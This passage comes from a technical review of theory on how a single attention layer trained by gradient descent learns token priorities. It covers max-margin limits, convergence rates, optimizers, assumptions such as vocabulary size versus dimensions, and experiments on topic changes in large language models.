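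Normalization helps less than expected on data with cycles, because steps of a fixed length cannot settle at $W^{\text{fin}}$. With $\eta = 0.01$ on the five-example data set, the iterates end up jumping back and forth across $W^{\text{fin}}$, about 0.005 to either side, and this movement makes up most of each step's length. $C$ would then reach only about 10 after 4,000 steps, although the steps have a total length of 40. The jumping is consistent with the reported distance of less than 0.01, and may explain why the correlation was a little lower on general data than on acyclic data.

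The run with 10,000 tokens breaks Assumption 1, which requires $K \le d$. Li and colleagues avoided this limit by using a mask that sums the attention on each distinct token directly, without a prediction head. The loss is still convex in $W$, so the result supports their view that the limit is only there to make the proof convenient. The run is weaker evidence about soft composition. If the tokens were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, as the appendix describes, two of the 16 inputs would share a query token in only about 1% of instances. A single example cannot create a cycle, so soft composition would almost never occur. The reported distance of 0.025 is hard to reconcile with this unless the run sampled tokens differently.

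### How fast training converges

The theorem gives no rate, but for the five-example data set we can work out the late stages of training from the gradient. With a step size of 0.25 and $W(0) = 0$, $C(\tau)$ is close to $\log(0.25\,\tau)$. It is about 6.9 after 4,000 steps, 12.4 after a million steps, and 20 after two billion steps. The angle between $W(\tau)$ and $W^{\text{svm}}$ is about $0.92/C$ radians, so it shrinks only roughly in proportion to $1/\log\tau$.

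The layer's behaviour on the training inputs settles much sooner. After 4,000 steps, *q* gets about 0.03% of the attention on the input *a, b, q*, and the gap between *a* and *b* is within about 0.002 of $\log 3$. Both errors shrink like $1/\tau$. The slow convergence in direction matters mainly for new inputs where the layer has to compare tokens it never compared in training.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have proved a general convergence rate for attention trained on data with cycles. The closest proven result is for two-class logistic regression on partly separable data. Ji and Telgarsky showed that, with step sizes that decrease like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the squared error in the direction is at most of order $\log\log t/\log t$, and the squared error in the finite offset is at most of order $(\log t)^2/\sqrt{t}$. The offset again converges far faster than the direction.

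Without cycles, and with other training methods, much faster rates are available. Huang and colleagues use normalized gradient descent in two stages. They first train the feed-forward layer on single-token inputs, where every token has one fixed successor, and then freeze it and train the attention matrix. That matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$, compared with $\log t$ for plain gradient descent. One minus its cosine with the maximum-margin solution is at most

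$$\frac{54\,N L_{\max}^4\,\|W^*\|^4 \log^2 t}{t\,\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of distinct training sentences, $L_{\max}$ the greatest sentence length and $W^*$ the maximum-margin solution. The training loss approaches its minimum exponentially fast. The constant in the bound is enormous, however. For two sentences of at most three tokens, with $\|W^*\| = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound guarantees nothing until $t$ is about 340 million. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, with 20 tokens, 900 steps per stage were enough to show the predicted convergence.

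Wu and colleagues analyse Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices that has done well in training large language models. Muon takes a running average of the gradients, keeps the average's singular vectors and sets its nonzero singular values to one. This changes the limit as well as the speed, because Muon approaches the largest possible margin for a given largest singular value, while gradient descent does so for a given sum of squared entries. With step sizes that fall like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the gap to the best margin is at most of order $(1+\log t)/\sqrt{t}$. This schedule has the fastest bound of the power-law schedules they considered. In their experiments, it also left the smallest gap after 8,000 steps for all three initial step sizes they used.

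The same paper has a result for Adam, which Soudry and colleagues had warned might not find the usual maximum-margin solution. Adam divides each entry of its update by a running estimate of that entry's size plus a small constant. Wu and colleagues prove that if this constant stays fixed, Adam converges to the same direction as gradient descent, with a margin gap of order $1/\log t$ for most of the step-size schedules they allow. Late in training the gradients are much smaller than the constant, so Adam stops rescaling individual entries and acts like gradient descent with momentum.

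Both papers assume separable data, meaning that some matrix scores the right token strictly above all the others in every training input. This rules out cycles. Both also assume that the right token occurs at least as often in each input as any other token.

In return, Wu and colleagues can bound how far predictions fall short on new inputs where the learned priorities rank the right token above every other token, directly or through a chain. The model gives the correct next token its highest possible probability when all attention is on the right token. After $t$ steps, the actual probability is below this maximum by at most a constant times $t^{C_2}e^{-C_3\sqrt{t}}$, where $C_2$ and $C_3$ are positive constants that do not depend on $t$.

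## What the assumptions exclude and how the result is used to explain attention

### Answers that are not in the input

After "The capital of France is", the next token should be *Paris*, which does not occur in the input. Assumption 2 excludes such examples, which would have no effect on $W$ anyway. The layer could learn from "Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is", but it would learn only to rank *Paris* above the other tokens in the input when the last token is *is*. It would apply the same ranking to "The capital of Japan is".

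An ordinary attention layer can produce *Paris* because it also has a trained value matrix $V$. The score of token $y$ is then

$$\sum_t s_t\, c_y^\top V x_t ,$$

so the layer can attend to *France* and let $V$ turn that embedding into one to which the head vector for *Paris* responds. Training $V$ has the same effect as replacing each head vector $c_y$ with $V^\top c_y$, and Assumption 1 holds exactly those vectors fixed.

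Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, make the opposite simplification. They fix the key-query matrix at zero and train only the value and output matrices, for example to predict *Bob* from *Alice, husband*. Both input tokens always get half the attention, so the value and output matrices must store the facts. Gradient descent again favours a maximum-margin solution, in which all candidates for Bob's wife get the same score. This explains the reversal curse, where a model trained on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob fails to name Bob's wife. Adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data gives the right answer the highest score. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, this raised the success rate on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%.

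*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (Shi and Cao, 2025) trains $W$ and $V$ together. A walker on a circle of $K$ places steps clockwise with probability $p$ and anticlockwise otherwise, and a one-layer model with positional information predicts the next place, so copying the current place would always be wrong. After training, nearly all attention goes to the current place, and $V$ matches the table of step probabilities up to scale. The model still retrieves one token, as in the theory of Li and colleagues, but the probabilities of the possible next tokens come from $V$ instead of from how attention is divided between tokens.

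The starting point matters when both matrices are trained, unlike in the convex problem of Li and colleagues, where zero is as good a starting point as any other. Even when $p = 1$ and the next place is certain, a model that starts from zero does no better than chance if its inputs cover whole laps of the circle. Attention starts out uniform, and the average over whole laps is the same for every input. Training therefore makes $V$ score all places equally, which leaves $W$ without a gradient. Random starting weights help somewhat.

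### More tokens than dimensions

Assumption 1 also requires at least as many embedding dimensions as tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions. With so few dimensions, the scores in $W$ can't all vary freely, and Graph-SVM may have no solution. Li and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 512, using a vocabulary of 512 tokens and 16 inputs of 128 tokens each. They interpret the results to mean that a layer with too few dimensions satisfies the priorities from as much of the training data as it can, and follows a relaxed Graph-SVM for that part.

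Real models also train their embeddings. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) studies attention whose embeddings train jointly with a special classification token. In *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) allow fewer dimensions than tokens, but their model has no attention and predicts the next token from the current one alone. They prove that if the table of true log-probabilities has a low rank, a dimension of order $\sqrt{K}$ is enough for training from random embeddings to remove more than seven eighths of the excess loss of uniform guessing. For 50,000 tokens, $\sqrt{K}$ is about 224, before an unspecified constant factor. They present this as a step towards models with attention and list Li and colleagues' analysis among those that still need $d \ge K$.

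### When training settles on a different ranking

Suppose the head vector $c_y$ also responds to tokens other than $y$. Write $\gamma_t = c_y^\top x_t$ for its response to position $t$ and $z_t$ for the attention score there. The log-loss on one example is

$$\log \sum_t e^{z_t} \;-\; \log \sum_t \gamma_t\, e^{z_t} .$$

Under Assumption 1, only the correct token has a nonzero $\gamma_t$, so the second term is linear in the scores. If several $\gamma_t$ are positive, that term is the negative of a log-sum-exp and therefore concave, so the loss need not be convex. Squared loss need not be convex either, because it has no logarithm to cancel the exponential. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Markov*, found that training can also get stuck in practice. Their one-layer transformers, trained on sequences from Markov chains, often ended in local minima, where they predicted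 the overall token frequencies and ignored the current token.

Li and colleagues describe where such training ends by building "pseudo" graphs from the trained layer rather than from the correct answers. For each training input, they draw an edge from every token that receives attention to every token in the input. This needs a cut-off in practice, since softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention. Suppose *a* always follows the input *a, b, q*, but the trained layer attends only to *b*, because the head vector for *a* responds to *b* almost as strongly as to *a*. The ordinary graph then has the edge $a \to b$, while the pseudo graph has $b \to a$. They derive the components, Graph-SVM and the finite part from the pseudo graphs as before, which gives a "local" solution.

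They tested this with eight tokens in eight dimensions and four inputs of six tokens, averaging over 100 random instances. They required only that the head respond to the correct token more than to any other. With both squared loss and cross-entropy, the loss language models normally use, the cosine similarity between the trained matrix and the local Graph-SVM solution exceeded 0.99. Under cross-entropy, the finite part of the trained matrix was about 0.09 from the local solution and 9.59 from the global one.

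Under squared loss, the layer selected a single token per input, so there was no finite part to compare. Li and colleagues say this happened because squared loss favours the most frequent answers. But squared loss does not always have this effect. If the input *a, b* is followed by *a* three times and by *b* once, and Assumption 1 holds, the total loss is $3(1-p)^2 + p^2$ when *a* gets attention $p$. The minimum is at $p = 3/4$, the same split as under log-loss.

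Because the pseudo graph comes from the trained layer, it cannot be used to predict which ranking will result from training. The tests support the narrower claim that the layer implements that ranking with the maximum margin. Li and colleagues left a proof and a rigorous definition of the local finite part for later work.

### What a large corpus does to the graph

Hard retrieval requires at least one strict priority, and adding data tends to remove strict priorities. With enough random examples, all tokens merge into one component, so $W^{\text{svm}} = 0$ and only the finite part remains.

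Natural text also tends to produce ties, because the same tokens can have different continuations and one exception is enough. An input that ends in *the* and contains both *cat* and *dog* might continue with either. Suppose *cat* comes next in 999 out of 1,000 such inputs and *dog* in the remaining one. The chance that 10,000 of these inputs contain no exception is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so *cat* and *dog* will almost certainly be tied in a large corpus.

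In the random examples, any token in the input could come next, but in text many tokens never follow *the*. Such a token has no outgoing edges in the graph for *the*, so it cannot be part of a cycle. The tokens that have followed *the* would probably form one large component, ranked above those that never have. Hard retrieval would then only stop the layer from copying tokens that never follow the query token. The preference for *cat* over *dog* would come from $W^{\text{fin}}$ and could still be strong, since a score gap of 6.9 corresponds to odds of 999 to 1.

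### The layer as a reweighted Markov chain

Ildiz and colleagues, who include all five original authors, study a case with no hard retrieval. They treat the layer as the frequency-weighted Markov chain described earlier and ask whether $W$ can be recovered from the tokens the layer samples in response to prompts. All transition probabilities are positive, so with enough samples every token in a prompt is eventually sampled as the next token, and all tokens in the prompt are tied under its query token.

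The true matrix can be recovered if and only if, for every query token, each token in the vocabulary occurs in at least one prompt that ends in that query token. Gradient descent from zero then converges to the true matrix, which is finite. With $n$ samples, the squared error is at most of order $K^2/n$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Ildiz and colleagues also use the frequency weighting to explain why language models repeat themselves. Each token the layer produces becomes more frequent in the input, and so more likely to come next. For example, a two-token chain might give the weaker token probability $p < 1/2$ before weighting, whatever the current token is. If that token makes up a small share $x$ of the text so far, its chance of coming next is about $\frac{p}{1-p}\,x$. For $p = 1/4$ this is a third of its current share, so the share keeps shrinking and is of order $t^{-2/3}$ after $t$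 tokens, or roughly one in 10,000 after a million. The weaker token still keeps appearing, but at longer and longer intervals.

In a simulation with six tokens, one token came to dominate within 500 steps. When Ildiz and colleagues prevented tokens from following themselves, two tokens dominated instead. They compare this with an answer from GPT-2 that keeps repeating one sentence. The comparison is only partly convincing, because GPT-2 reproduces a whole sentence in the right order, which a layer without positional information cannot do.

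### Where a head looks and what it copies

Researchers who study trained transformers commonly separate where an attention head attends from what it passes on. In the model of Li and colleagues, $W$ determines where the head attends, and the identity value matrix makes it pass on the token it attends to, so the theory describes a copying head. A well-known kind of copying head, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. On *a, b, c, a* it predicts *b*, and on *a, c, b, a* it predicts *c*. The layer of Li and colleagues gives the same output for both inputs because they have the same last token and the same token counts. If it trains on both equally often, it ranks *b* and *c* equally and gives each half the attention.

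Adding positions to the model is not enough to fix this. In an extension by Ildiz and colleagues, each position $t$ adds a vector $u_t$ to the embedding of its token, and the attention score becomes

$$(x_t + u_t)^\top W\, (x_T + u_T) .$$

This expands into four terms, which pair the token or position at $t$ with the token or position at the end. Such a layer can, for example, favour recent tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that the positional terms in GPT-2's weights produce this preference. But none of the four terms depends on which token came just before position $t$, and an induction head needs that information.

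Two layers can do this if the first adds information about the preceding token to each position and the second attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. Makkuva and colleagues found that transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads on their Markov data, while single-layer transformers could not.

Token-priority graphs are hard to extend to a second layer, because its inputs are mixtures that depend on the context, not a fixed list of $K$ embeddings that can be ranked. Li and colleagues leave multiple layers, multiple heads and feed-forward layers to future work.

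### Topics as sets of graphs

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez apply the ranking to conversation. They train one layer on topic A and another on topics A and B, then compare the two layers' predictions on inputs from topic A. Two of their three theorems were covered earlier, including the one showing that a topic change requires some lower-priority token to appear more often than every top-priority token.

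The remaining theorem is about long and ambiguous inputs. It assumes that the input's tokens are drawn independently from a fixed set, and that each top-priority token is more likely to be drawn than any lower-priority one. The probability of a topic change then tends to zero as the input gets longer. Having more top-priority tokens, which Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez interpret as greater ambiguity, does not make it more likely that a lower-priority token outnumbers them all. By contrast, they expect people's thoughts to wander more in long conversations. The result for long inputs depends heavily on the assumption about the draws, because if a lower-priority token were the most likely draw, long inputs would almost always meet the condition that a topic change requires.

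These topic changes also depend on rescaling $W$ to size 1. A token whose score is lower by $g$ outweighs a higher-scoring token only if it occurs more than $e^g$ times as often, which is about 148 times for $g = 5$. Without rescaling, training widens the gap until a lower-priority token can never outweigh a higher-priority one.

Rescaling can make the gap very small instead. If ten query tokens each had a graph like the one in the five-example data set, $W^{\text{svm}}$ would have size $\sqrt{10}$. Rescaling it to size 1 would shrink the gap to 0.32, and a lower-priority token would need to occur only 1.4 times as often to outweigh a higher-priority one. With 10,000 such query tokens, the gap would be 0.01, and the layer would copy more or less the most frequent token.

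Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez ran simulations with ten tokens and 5,000 test inputs per setting. Topic changes were rare, and their rate did not simply decline with input length. It was zero at length 4, 1.4% at length 16, 0.34% at length 128 and zero at length 512. When they increased the number of edges drawn for each graph from 4 to 18, the rate fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. They report that 99.98% of all 85,000 inputs agree with their frequency condition, but about 99% of the inputs had no topic change and so agree automatically. Their percentages imply about 670 topic changes, of which about 17 broke the condition. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez attribute these violations to small approximation errors in the softmax.

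Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also tested four large language models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Claude-3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the first 10 to 150 words of a research paper's abstract and had it continue the abstract twice, once with excerpts from that paper alone and once with excerpts from a second paper added. They did this for 100 papers, each paired with five others, and measured how similar the two continuations were. Similarity tended to rise with the length of the prompt, and it did not appear to fall for papers with more ambiguous topics.

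Both results match the theorem, but they are weak evidence for it. A longer shared opening should make the continuations more alike however attention works. The tests measured neither attention scores nor token priorities, and included no human participants for the comparison with human thought.
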